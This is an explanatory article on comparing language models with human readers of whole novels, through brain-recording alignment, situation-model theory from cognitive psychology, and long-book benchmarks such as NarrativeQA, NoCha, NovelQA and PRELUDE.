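# Human comprehension of full narratives and books as a benchmark for brain-aligned language models

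## Comparing a language model with a reader of a long story

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. To find out whether a model understands stories as people do, researchers give the same story to the model and to human readers. They then compare the model's answers with the readers' answers, and activity inside the model with activity in the readers' brains. Researchers use several tests, with no single agreed benchmark, and most of the tests use stories far shorter than a novel.

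Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* is one of the few whole books used in this research. In *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 people who had recently finished the novel and asked them which of two passages came earlier. They put the same kind of question to language models. If a reader and a model both did well and could both name the murderer, we couldn't tell from their answers alone whether they had understood the same thing. The readers in this study answered about a week after finishing, on average, without looking at the book. By then a reader remembers little of the wording and mostly has a mental picture of the village, the suspects and their motives, which psychologists call a situation model. The model may have had every word of the novel available while it answered. Or it may never have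 processed the novel, and have learned the murderer's name from one of the many plot summaries on the internet.

### How a model takes in a book

Nearly all the models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in layers. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through the layers, each of which has two parts. The first part, attention, adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. For token $i$, it computes a weight $w_{ij}$ for each token $j$ up to and including $i$, with the weights summing to 1, and adds the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$'s list, where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of token $j$'s list. The second part, a small network, then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's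 list into a probability for every possible next token, and it produces answers by repeatedly predicting the next token.

A model's representation of a piece of text at a given layer is the list of numbers it holds there for that text. At the lowest level, the word "dagger" has the same list in any book, but further up the list can also reflect whose dagger it is and where someone last saw it. AlphaGalileo's *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI* reports a study in which early layers tracked simple features of words while deeper layers combined context, tone and meaning. Early brain responses matched the early layers, and later responses matched the deeper ones. Comparing a model with a person therefore always involves choosing a layer, and a modest model such as LLaMA-7B has 32.

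A language model can use only a limited stretch of earlier text at once, called its context window. Most of the models that Pink and colleagues tested in 2024 had a standard window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. The nine books in their study averaged 72,700 words, so the window held about 4% of a typical one. Context windows have since grown, and *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) put the complete text of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* into the prompt before asking its questions.

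A model's in-context memory comes from the text in its prompt. This memory is temporary activity that disappears when the prompt is removed. Parametric memory is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. To create parametric memory of the books, Pink and colleagues trained models further on them in chunks of 5,000 words, then asked about the passages with no book text in the prompt.

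Neither condition quite matches a human reader. In-context memory resembles an open-book exam. Parametric memory is more like recalling a book without having it open, but a model usually acquires it by adjusting its weights over a huge amount of text, whereas a person can form a usable memory of a novel from one reading. A model may also have learned about a book before the experiment. Pink and colleagues chose books that had only recently entered the US public domain, to lower the chance that models had trained on the text. This choice does much less to prevent exposure to reviews and summaries, which for a Christie novel had circulated for decades.

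### Answers, representations and brains

Researchers can compare a model with a reader at three levels: behaviour, internal representations and brain activity.

Behaviour is anything the model or the reader does with the text, and researchers can compare it without examining the reader's brain activity or the model's internal states. It includes answering questions and judging the order of events. It also includes reading itself, so researchers can check whether people slow down at words to which the model gave a low probability.

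Researchers can compare the internal representations of a model and a reader by checking which things each represents as similar. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a survey by Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. For example, *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) says a model's activity for "bicycle" should be more similar to its activity for "unicycle" than to its activity for "giraffe". Researchers can ask people for similarity judgments and infer their representations from the answers. With a novel, they could ask readers which suspects seem alike, then check whether the model's activity is also similar for those suspects.

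Researchers compare a language model with brain activity recorded while people read or listen to a text. They feed the same text to the language model and fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts the recordings from the language model's representations. The better the regression predicts recordings for text it was not fitted on, the higher the language model's brain alignment.

Three recording methods supply most of the data, and they differ in what they can detect. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag nerve cell activity by seconds. It locates activity well, in small cubes of tissue called voxels, but a whole-brain scan takes 1 to 4 seconds, according to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In one widely used experiment, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* at two words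 per second. At that speed, a single scan spans two to eight words.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, as often as every millisecond. Oota and colleagues rate its spatial resolution as low, while *Connecting Neural Response measurements & Computational Models of language* (2022) calls it relatively good, in the range of millimetres. They differ partly because the 2022 paper compares MEG with scalp electrodes, which have worse spatial resolution. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes placed directly on the surface of the brain and gives fine detail in both time and space. It requires surgery, so the data come only from patients who have the electrodes for medical reasons.

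Researchers studying how people follow long stories have to trade spatial detail against precise timing. *Statistical Opportunities in Neuroimaging* (2026) recommends fMRI for linking content to patterns of activity across the cortex, and faster methods for tracking processing over time. fMRI blurs activity over a few seconds, which is acceptable for studying how a plot builds up over an hour but not for studying the reaction to a single surprising word.

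### Why a match at one level proves little about another

A language model and a reader can identify the same murderer in a story by different processes. They can also represent the same fact but give different answers, because the language model's answers may never use that fact. An encoding model can use whichever parts of the language model's representation help it predict brain activity and ignore the rest, including the parts that drive the language model's answers.

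A language model's brain alignment can improve without a matching improvement on a measure of behaviour. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared 8 ordinary language models with 17 that had received extra training on following instructions. The extra training raised brain alignment by 6.2% on average over three sets of fMRI recordings, but it generally did not improve how well the models' word-by-word difficulty matched human reading times. Reading time is a narrow measure of behaviour, so the models' answers may still have become more human.

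A second case comes from *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight models of different sizes at 34 points in their training. Brain alignment rose along with performance on grammar tests and levelled off after roughly 4 billion tokens of text. World knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after that, in training runs of about 300 billion tokens. Two versions of the same model could therefore have nearly equal brain scores but give answers of very different quality. This result may not hold for novels, because the study covered only the brain's language network, a set of regions in the left hemisphere that respond selectively to language. Regions outside it may matter more for following a plot.

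Earlier research on vision found the same pattern. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe findings that models better at recognising objects often agree less with human judgments of similarity.

A close match between a language model and brain activity does not establish how either the model or the brain works. Murphy (2026) argues this in *No country for old linguists* against researchers who hope to use language models to explain language in the brain. Murphy accepts that matching representations can constrain hypotheses about the mechanism, but denies that they identify it. This seems right, especially for stories, because there are so many ways to keep track of what is going on.

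In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system's goals and conduct fit human values. Brain alignment means only that a model's representations match brain activity for the same text. A model could follow a poisoning plot exactly as a reader does and still help a user poison someone. Some researchers suspect that the two are connected. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) presents evidence that artificial agents with more human-like representations learn human values faster and more safely. That evidence concerns how easily a system learns values when someone tries to teach them, and a brain alignment score doesn't measure whether anyone has tried.

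### Why a whole book is a harder test

A detective novel requires a reader to remember much more than the few neighbouring sentences that are enough to understand most sentences. The solution in an Agatha Christie novel changes the meaning of remarks that the reader passed over hundreds of pages earlier, and a reader who remembers only the last chapter can't see why it works. A question that tests understanding of the book has to require the reader or model to connect passages that are far apart.

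When the answer to a question about a long story is in one paragraph, a model with a large context window can often just find that paragraph, without connecting it to the rest of the story. *Training language models for deeper understanding improves brain alignment* raises the concern that models accepting very long inputs may be learning heuristics that solve the tasks without understanding the text as a whole. Short texts make it hard to distinguish such heuristics from understanding, because they contain little to search through or connect.

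Long texts are also hard to use in experiments. Of the five sets of brain recordings that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, three consist of isolated sentences or short passages. The other two count as long because people listened to entire stories, but these are still much shorter than a book. *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a book-length recording. It used MEG to record one person listening to all nine Sherlock Holmes books, 68 hours in total, and another 32 people listening to two chapters each. The purpose was to decode words from brain activity, eventually for people with severe paralysis, so the checks on comprehension were light. After each chapter, the main listener answered one question with two options, such as whether the victim's body was in the bedroom or the garden, so a guess would be right half the time. The recording therefore contains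 almost no evidence of how the listener understood the story.

### The BrainAlign project

Mariya Toneva leads BrainAlign, a project at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken that attempts to combine the brain recordings with the whole books. She won a European Research Council Starting Grant for it in 2025, worth nearly 1.5 million euros over five years. Its stated subject is "brain-aligned language models for long-range language understanding and neuroscientific insight". In *Spotlight on Mariya Toneva* (2025), a profile by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, she describes the goal as bringing language models closer to human understanding "by directly aligning them with the human brain".

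The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems wrote on its news page *When AI and Humans Stumble Over Program Code* (2025) that language models still had trouble with things such as human intent. They had improved mostly by getting larger, which the institute thought required too much data, computing power and energy to continue. It called the brain "the only system we trust to truly understand complex language", but said that findings about the brain had usually taken years to reach AI and that no animal was suitable for studying the mechanisms of language. BrainAlign would therefore train models directly on brain recordings, a method that Toneva calls brain-tuning. Neuroscientists could also use the resulting models in their research, because they can examine and alter a model in ways they can't with a person.

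People can understand long stories, but that doesn't mean a model will learn to do so from recordings of their brain activity. An fMRI scan every few seconds captures only a little of what a reader is thinking, with a lot of noise, and a model could learn to predict the scans from something much simpler than the plot. The project therefore needs an independent test of understanding, which it plans to build. A job advertisement from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, *NLP & Behavioral Evaluation / Long-Range Language Understanding*, describes a game-like online platform where readers would answer questions about entire books. Researchers would use the data to evaluate both people and models, instead of relying on short excerpts and artificial search tasks as most existing tests do.

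This work is at an early stage. The advertisement is for the September 2026 hiring round, and the new researcher will be responsible for developing the platform. A companion advertisement from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, *NeuroAI position*, describes the project as "newly funded", with a planned team of three postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students. The position involves working out how to combine fMRI data from different experiments. This is a pressing need because tuning a large model takes more brain data than any one study usually provides, as Toneva (2026) explains in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*.

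## What understanding a whole narrative consists of

Toneva's planned platform will ask people about entire books, so its designers will have to decide which answers show understanding. Cognitive scientists have an account of understanding that could guide them, although they built it mostly from texts shorter than a page. On this account, a person understands a story by building a mental representation of the situation it describes and updating it as the story goes on.

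Until the early 1980s, many psychologists, perhaps most, took comprehension to mean building a representation of the text itself rather than of the situation it describes, according to *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998). The difference matters a great deal for language models, which can have a text available word for word.

"Understanding" here means what a representation allows a person or a model to do, such as explain a character's action or notice a contradiction, whether or not they experience anything. Even in people, experience is a poor guide to how comprehension works. Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, observed that comprehension feels very simple, but argued that many overlapping processes produce it.

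### Wording, propositions and situations

Kintsch and van Dijk described these processes in terms of propositions, units of meaning that consist of a predicate and the things it applies to. "Marta borrowed the boat" expresses (BORROW, MARTA, BOAT), and "Paul owned the boat" expresses (OWN, PAUL, BOAT). The two propositions are connected because they share BOAT.

Working memory is too small for a reader to check a whole text for such connections at once. In Kintsch and van Dijk's model, the reader takes in a few propositions at a time and carries a small number of them forward. If the next batch shares an element with those, reading continues. Otherwise the reader searches everything read so far and, if that fails, infers a new proposition that connects the two. The model also has rules for reducing the propositions to a gist. The reader can drop a proposition that nothing later depends on,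 replace several with a more general one, or replace a series of steps with the activity they add up to, so that ordering, eating and paying become a meal in a restaurant.

Sentences can share elements and still not make sense together. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a passage about a Danish fishmonger, his cousin in prison, his wife's lost bathing cap, and her double-parked car. Each sentence connects to the one before it, but the passage doesn't describe a single situation.

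In a 1983 book, van Dijk and Kintsch added the situation model to their theory. The psychologist Gernsbacher quotes their definition: "the cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about. The theory now had three levels. The surface level holds the exact words, the textbase holds the propositions, and the situation model combines what the text describes with what the reader already knew or inferred.

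An experiment from 1972, which Zwaan and Radvansky describe, shows why the third level is necessary. Some people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Others heard that the turtles rested beside the log. Later, both groups were asked whether they had heard a version in which the fish swam beneath "it", meaning the log. People who had heard "on" often thought they had, and people who had heard "beside" rarely did. The change in wording was the same for both groups, but a fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log, so for the first group the two versions described the same scene. A language model with the original sentence in its prompt could check the wording, which would make it more accurate than the people but less like them.

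*The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995) proposed that readers connect events in a story along five dimensions: time, space, protagonist, causality and intentionality (the characters' goals). A reader of a detective novel might connect two events because they happened on the same evening or in the same room, because they involved the same suspect, because one led to the other, or because both served the same plan. Three years later, Zwaan and Radvansky complained that nearly all experiments still studied one dimension at a time, usually either space or causes and motives.

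A situation model represents one particular situation, while a schema is general knowledge of how situations of some kind usually go. Readers with a good schema for detective novels may guess that the culprit is someone above suspicion, and they may be right without having understood anything about the particular novel. Language models were trained on a great many detective novels, so correct guesses of this kind are a serious problem for anyone testing their comprehension.

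### How quickly people lose the wording

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs tested how long people remember the exact form of what they hear. She played 24 recorded passages to 96 people. After each passage they heard one test sentence and had to say whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage. Some test sentences were identical, some had a new meaning, and some kept the meaning but changed the form, for example from the active to the passive voice. The passage continued for 0, 80 or 160 syllables between the original sentence and the test.

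When tested immediately, people were good at recognising every kind of sentence. After 80 syllables, or about twenty to thirty seconds of speech, they did little better than guess at whether the form had changed, but they still noticed changes of meaning. Sachs concluded that people store the original form of a sentence only for the short time they need to understand the sentence.

Her experiment separated wording from meaning, but not the textbase from the situation model. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) reports an experiment by Susan Zimny that separated those too. Zimny wrote 18 texts of 150 to 200 words about routine activities such as going to the cinema. Different groups took a recognition test immediately or after 40 minutes, two days or four days. They said whether they had seen each of five sentences before: a sentence from the text, a paraphrase, an inference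 that readers reliably make, a new sentence that suited the context, and an unrelated sentence.

The sentence from the text matches a reader's memory at all three levels, the paraphrase at two and the inference only at the level of the situation model. Kintsch and colleagues could therefore estimate the strength of each level by subtraction. They used $d'$, which here measures how well people distinguished a type of sentence from the unrelated one:

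- surface memory = $d'_{\text{original}} - d'_{\text{paraphrase}}$
- textbase memory = $d'_{\text{paraphrase}} - d'_{\text{inference}}$
- situation memory = $d'_{\text{inference}} - d'_{\text{new but suitable}}$

Surface memory appeared only on the immediate test. Textbase memory was strong at first and then weakened, but some remained after four days. Situation memory stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues warn that forgetting depends on the material and the task, and that in other experiments people have remembered wording for a long time or forgotten the situation. An evening at the cinema is also easy to reconstruct from general knowledge, but the plot of a Christie novel is much harder, so we shouldn't expect readers to remember it as well.

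This pattern of loss is one of the clearest differences between people and a language model with the text in its prompt. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, raise it as a problem for comparisons between models and the brain. Researchers often give the model the same preceding text that participants read, but people seem to extract the meaning and discard the exact words, so the two probably hold that text in memory very differently.

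### A passage that needs a topic

People can know every word of a passage and still not understand it. In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a passage about washing clothes that never mentions clothes or washing. It calls the procedure "quite simple" and explains that you arrange things into groups, that one pile may be enough, and that it is better to do too few things at once than too many.

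InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)*, a summary for psychology students, describes an experiment with 52 participants. Eighteen learned the topic of a recording before they heard it, 17 learned it afterwards and 17 never learned it. They rated their comprehension from 1 to 7 and then wrote down as much as they could remember, which two judges scored against a list of 18 ideas. People who knew the topic beforehand gave an average rating of 4.5 and recalled 5.8 ideas, while those who never learned it gave 2.3 and recalled 2.8. People who learned it afterwards did no better, with an average rating of 2.1 and 2.7 ideas recalled.

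Everybody in the study presumably knew how to wash clothes, but that knowledge helped only if they could use it while listening. Bransford and Johnson also ran a version with five groups, which Nail IB's *The Power of Context in Text Comprehension* summarises. Its passage made sense only with a picture of a man serenading a woman in a tall building through a loudspeaker hanging from balloons. People who saw the picture first recalled 8 of 14 ideas, compared with 3.6 for people who saw it afterwards. Another group first saw the same objects in a different arrangement and recalled only 4, which suggests that knowing what was in the scene helped little without knowing how the objects were related.

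In this experiment, a transformer would probably lose much less than people do from learning the topic late. Its attention works only backwards, so a title at the end cannot change the representations it has already computed for the passage. But while it answers, it can attend to the title and every word of the passage together, so it can still reinterpret the wording.

### Stories as networks of causes

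Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek proposed in 1985 that readers represent a story largely as a network of causes. An earlier theory had treated a story as a chain, in which each event has at most one cause and one consequence. In a network, an event can have several causes and consequences, and a cause can be far from its consequence in the text. Fletcher and Bloom (1988), in *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, describe the reader in this theory as solving the problem of how the story's opening led to its outcome.

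Cevasco and van den Broek (2019), in *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension*, set out the criteria for a causal link. A cause can't come after its effect, and the effect would not have happened without it. The cause must also still be in force when the effect happens, as a goal is while someone pursues it. The theory has four kinds of link: a goal motivates an attempt to reach it, an event causes a psychological reaction, an event causes a physical change, or an event merely makes another one possible.

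The following invented story has twelve events. The last two columns give each event's direct causes and its total number of links, counting both causes and consequences.

| No. | Event | Direct causes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marta took her brother Paul's boat out without asking. | none | 2 |
| 2 | She hit a rock and cracked the hull. | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | She filled the crack with putty and told nobody. | 2 | 3 |
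| 4 | She bought bread on her way home. | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A month later, their neighbour Viktor fell ill. | none | 2 |
| 6 | Viktor's wife, Hanna, begged Paul to fetch the doctor from the mainland. | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | Paul set off in his boat. | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | The putty gave way and the boat began to fill with water. | 2, 3, 7 | 4 |
| 9 | Paul turned back. | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | Viktor died that night. | 5, 9 | 4 |
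| 11 | Hanna called Paul a coward in front of the whole village. | 9, 10 | 2 |
| 12 | Marta sold her piano and left the money at Hanna's door. | 3, 10 | 2 |

The link from 3 to 8 passes the test because Paul would presumably have had the hull mended if Marta had told him about the crack. The link from 9 to 10 is less certain, since the doctor might not have been able to save Viktor. Analysts often have to make judgments like this, so a causal network is partly an interpretation of the story.

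The theory predicts that readers will remember the leak and Viktor's death best, because these have the most links, and the bread worst. Experiments with real stories support this kind of prediction. Cevasco and van den Broek report that people rate events with more causal links as more important, put them in summaries more often, and recall them more often and more quickly. Drama can't fully explain this, though events with many links may also be more dramatic, because other studies they review found that people remembered the same event better when it was part of the causal chain than when it led nowhere.

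There is also evidence that readers make the links themselves. In *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts*, van den Broek and Lorch tested how quickly people recognised events from short stories they had read. People recognised an event faster just after seeing one of its causes than just after an unrelated event.

Some questions about Marta's story can be answered from one sentence. A program could answer "What did Marta fill the crack with?" by searching for the word "crack". "Why did Paul turn back?" needs two neighbouring sentences. "Why did Marta leave money at Hanna's door?" is much harder. Sentence 11 comes just before the gift, but it concerns Hanna's anger at Paul and doesn't explain why Marta would leave Hanna money. The reader has to go back to the putty, connect it with the leak, Paul's return and Viktor's death, and infer guilt that no sentence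 in the story mentions.

The distance between the passages matters less than whether the reader has to combine them. If 300 pages separated the bread from the end of the story, "What did Marta buy?" would become a hard memory question, but the reader would still need only one sentence to answer it. Schemas can also let a reader guess an answer without combining passages. A person who read only sentence 12 might guess that Marta felt guilty, because characters who give money away in secret often do. A better question would ask what she felt guilty about, or what Hanna would need to learn before she stopped blaming Paul. The second requires keeping track of what each character knows.

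### Forgetful readers, perfect quoters and ambiguous endings

Suppose a reader finished a murder mystery a month ago. She has forgotten most of the names and nearly all the clues, but she can still explain why the murderer did it. On the situation-model account, she understood at least the central part of the book, and she has forgotten the rest in roughly the order we would expect from Zimny's results. But if she can't say how the detective ruled out the butler, a test given now can't show whether she never understood it or understood it and then forgot.

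Comprehension and memory are different, but each affects the other. Bransford and Johnson's participants remembered little because they had not understood the passage, and a reader who has forgotten chapter 2 may fail to understand chapter 30. Recall is therefore useful evidence of comprehension but not a direct measure of it.

A system that can quote any line of the novel but cannot describe what changed between two chapters has a perfect surface level, but so does a searchable e-book. To describe the change, the system would have to compare the situations at the end of each chapter and recognize, for example, that the inspector no longer trusts the doctor. In *Textverstehen*, a German overview of text comprehension, Richter and Schnotz (2018) say that a reader who has built only a textbase has a rudimentary understanding. A system that can only quote has not shown even that much. However,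 its failure to describe the change doesn't prove that it has no representation of it.

Good answers don't prove understanding either, because a system can get them from a plot summary, from a schema or by ruling out implausible options. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, say that multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions are often better suited to testing the textbase, and essays and open-ended short answers to testing the situation model. They were advising university teachers, and they allow for exceptions. A multiple-choice question about what Hanna doesn't know could test a situation model well if all the wrong options were plausible. Open-ended questions have no options to rule out, but someone has to grade the answers.

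Two careful readers might also disagree about an ambiguous ending. In Marta's story, one could think that Paul's return caused Viktor's death, and the other that Viktor would have died anyway, and both readings fit the text. Wolfe and Bowdle note that situation models vary with the reader's knowledge and goals, and researchers have produced disagreements on purpose by giving two groups different introductions to the same story. So readers can understand a story without agreeing about it, as long as the text allows each reader's situation model. Marta's story doesn't allow one in which Paul cracked the hull.

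Literary interpretation goes further than any of this. Two people with identical situation models can disagree about whether the piano is a just penalty, or whether the story is really about small communities. Graders can't fairly use an answer key to mark one of them wrong, but they can check whether both know what happened and ask which passages support their readings.

### What changes over a whole novel

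A person can hear a ten-minute story in one sitting, with the opening still fairly fresh at the end. A novel may take a week or more, so the gap between an early clue and its explanation may be longer than the four days after which Kintsch and colleagues stopped testing. Readers therefore forget parts of a novel while they are still working to understand it, as well as afterward. In Kintsch and van Dijk's model, a reader who can't connect a new sentence to recent ones searches all the earlier propositions, and can reread the text to find them. That is reasonable for a paragraph, but a reader of a novel needs to remember a good deal about the missing clue to know which chapter to look in.

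People also put novels down and come back to them later, but psychologists have studied interruptions only on a very small scale. In a 1984 experiment that Lorch (1993) describes, people read texts of eight sentences and usually had to do another task after the fourth. The experimenters timed their reading of the fifth sentence, with or without a reminder of what they had been reading. Someone who picks up a novel after three days away has to recover the situation in several subplots, usually with no reminder except the book itself.

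Following subplots requires linking events between episodes as well as within them, and the links between episodes seem to be harder. *The Achievement of Global Coherence through Local Causal Inferences in Narrative Comprehension* describes a study of 757 American school pupils from third to twelfth grade, who read stories with nearly identical content but different structures. Pupils came to understand relations within an episode before relations between episodes. The stories were short and many of the readers were children, so the study can't show how well adults understand a thirty-chapter book. But the results suggest that a test with questions only about single scenes could overstate a reader's understanding.

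Understanding a narrative also involves revising beliefs that turn out to be false. A detective novel leads readers to build the wrong situation model and later to replace it. They still need to remember what they used to believe, or the solution won't surprise them. According to event segmentation theory, readers do much of their ordinary updating at the boundaries between events, but a solution in the last chapter can change the meaning of events throughout the book at once.

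Very little research follows readers through all this. *From Words to Worlds*, a review of 25 years of work on situation models, identifies four main developments, and reading a whole book is not one of them. The four are grounded cognition (the idea that understanding draws on perception and action), comprehension across several texts, visual media such as films and comics, and everyday events.

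One practical reason is that an analyst building a complete causal network would have to consider every pair of events. With $n$ events there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so Marta's story has 66. A novel of 72,700 words, the average length in Pink and colleagues' study, has about 5,000 sentences, which would make roughly 12.5 million pairs if each sentence counted as an event. Even for short texts, Kintsch and colleagues admitted that psychologists usually had no clear idea which situation model a reader would build, which is why Zimny wrote about predictable things like a trip to the cinema. Nobody has a complete account of what a reader of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* should have in mind by the last page. Researchers who test people or models on whole novels therefore have to choose particular questions and hope that these depend on the parts of the situation that matter.

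## Questions and claims about whole novels

A test of whether a language model understands a novel has to block three shortcuts: remembering the book or its reviews from training (called contamination), finding the answer in a single passage, and ruling out implausible options. Researchers have designed several tests to do this, but none blocks all three.

The papers that introduced the four main tests report scores for models from 2025 or earlier. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the scores are more useful for understanding how the tests work than for judging current models.

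### Questions written from plot summaries

People who write questions with a text in front of them tend to ask about single sentences. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, tried to prevent this by showing question writers only plot summaries. They collected 1,572 books and film scripts, averaging about 60,000 tokens, and matched each with its Wikipedia summary of about 650 tokens. Online workers read the summaries and wrote 46,765 questions for imaginary students who had read the full stories.

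One sentence in a summary can condense several chapters, so answering a question based on it may require several parts of the story. For example, one question about the script of *Jacob's Ladder* concerns the injury that kills Jacob. An attacker stabs him with a bayonet early on, but readers learn only at the end that he died of the wound.

Models have to write their own answers, so they can't get clues from answer options, but scoring is harder. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the model's answer and a reference answer. For example, the reference answer to "How is Oscar related to Dana?" might be "her son", and a model might write "he is her son". The shared words make up all of the reference but only half of the model's answer, so the score is 0.67 if it is calculated as the harmonic mean of the two fractions. "Dana's baby"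 is also correct but would score 0.

For a human baseline, Kočiský and colleagues scored one person's answer against another's and got 57 out of 100. This score measures how similarly two informed people word an answer, and both may have been right far more than 57% of the time. Both had also seen only the summary, so the baseline doesn't show how well people answer after reading the book. The models of 2017 scored far lower. The best one given passages from the full stories got 14, and one given only the question got 13.

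A model can receive a NarrativeQA score without reading a book. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, used its questions but gave the models the summaries to read. The benchmark's design also does little to prevent contamination. Developers routinely train models on Wikipedia, so a model may have already seen the page someone used to write the question.

### True and false claims in pairs

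Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, took more care to avoid contamination. For their test, NoCha, they recruited readers of novels published in 2023 or 2024 to write pairs of claims, one true and one false, about the same event or character. For the story of Marta and the boat, a pair might be "Marta filled the crack with putty and told nobody" and "Marta filled the crack with putty and told Paul". The model gets the whole book and one claim at a time, and it earns credit only if it labels both claims correctly. NoCha has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, which average 127,000 tokens, or about 98,600 words.

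A model that guesses has a 50% chance of being right about each claim, but only a 25% chance of being right about a pair:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

A model that calls every claim true also gets 50% of the claims right, and it gets none of the pairs.

The rule made a large difference to GPT-4o, the best model in the original test in mid-2024. It labelled about 77% of single claims correctly but only 55.8% of pairs. We can work out what went wrong from the published counts. GPT-4o was right about 478 of 617 true claims, 468 of the 617 matching false claims, and both claims in 344 pairs, which leaves the following:

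| GPT-4o's labels for the two claims | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 344 |
| Both claims labelled true | 134 |
| Both claims labelled false | 124 |
| Both wrong | 15 |

A reader who mistakenly remembered that Marta had told Paul would get both claims wrong. GPT-4o almost never got both wrong. Nearly all its failures were pairs in which it gave both claims the same label, as if Marta had told Paul and also told nobody. In one real pair, a model rejected the true claim because a certain key had supposedly not been in a character's wooden chest, then did not object when the false claim put the key in the same chest. The model seems to have worked out each answer separately, from whatever it picked out of the text, rather than from a mistaken but consistent picture of the story.

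The human baseline of 97.4% is for single claims. Six people who had each read one of the books judged 152 claims in total and agreed with the original label on 148. If those claims formed 76 complete pairs, the human score on pairs would be between 94.7% and 97.4%, depending on how the four disagreements were spread across the pairs.

A model may not need the whole book to get both labels right. Annotators judged that one or two sentences were enough to check 12% of 121 pairs, that a longer continuous passage was enough for another 40%, and that the remaining 48% required reasoning over the whole book. Six commercial models together got 60% of the pairs right when one or two sentences were enough, 48% when a longer passage was enough, and 42% when the whole book was needed. Karpinska and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with only 50 excerpts found by keyword search, which made up 17% of the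 book on average. On the same set of pairs, it scored 51% with the excerpts and 58% with the whole book.

Still, NoCha is much harder than a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find an unrelated sentence that a researcher inserted into a long text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 100% on a simple version of that test with 128,000 tokens, but 40% on NoCha. Some models also did much worse on claims about one short story when they received the whole collection instead of just that story. Claude 3 Opus lost up to 44.5 points.

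Karpinska and colleagues keep most of the claims private and plan to add new books. They will have to keep adding them, because the training data for a 2026 model could include novels from 2024.

### Written answers, multiple choice and evidence

The novels in *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) are longer, averaging more than 200,000 tokens, and mostly older. Annotators, mainly students of English literature, wrote 2,305 questions about 89 novels they knew well and supplied the correct answer and evidence from the text for each question. About 35% of the questions require information from several paragraphs or chapters.

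Some of these are questions about how often something happens, such as how many times Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*. No single passage contains the answer, so a model has to use the whole book. But a person could fully understand that marriage without knowing the number. Counting questions make up a fifth of the test, and GPT-4 got only 21% of them right when it had to write the answer. This is a weakness, but we can infer little from it about whether GPT-4 had a good situation model.

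Models answer the questions both in writing and by choosing from four options. GPT-4 graded the written answers, and its grades agreed closely with those of human graders. For the human baseline, students answered 100 questions about five novels that they had read but had not written questions for. They scored 90% in writing and then 97% when given the four options.

GPT-4 scored 47% when it wrote its own answers and 72% when it chose from the options given. Wang and colleagues also tested it without the books, and it scored 34% and 61%. These scores roughly indicate how much the options help. If GPT-4 had memorized 34% of the answers in training and guessed the rest with a one-in-four chance, it would have scored about 51% on multiple choice. The other ten points probably came from partly memorized facts or from ruling out options that looked wrong.

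The gain from having the book was therefore only 11 to 13 points, but the comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4. Its context window held 128,000 tokens, and Wang and colleagues cut the ends off novels that didn't fit, so GPT-4 did not receive the final chapters of many books.

They also asked models to produce evidence for their answers, and had GPT-4 grade it against the students' evidence. GPT-4 averaged 32 out of 100 for its own evidence. Some marks were low because models didn't follow the instructions after such a long prompt. But a model that chooses the right option and can't support it may well have used a shortcut.

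### Invented backstories

Keeping a benchmark's answers private doesn't help much if they appear in reviews of the book. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing models on events that are not in the book. Two language models invented backstories for 40 characters from 13 novels. People who had read the novels several times then labelled 795 of these backstories as either consistent with the book or contradicting it.

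In one backstory, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, went to Goa, where he studied an ancient Indian medical text and laid the basis for his later expertise in poisons. The annotators called this a contradiction, because Faria never shows any medical expertise in the novel and doesn't speak Hindi. To reach that judgment, a reader has to know what Faria does throughout the book and notice what is missing.

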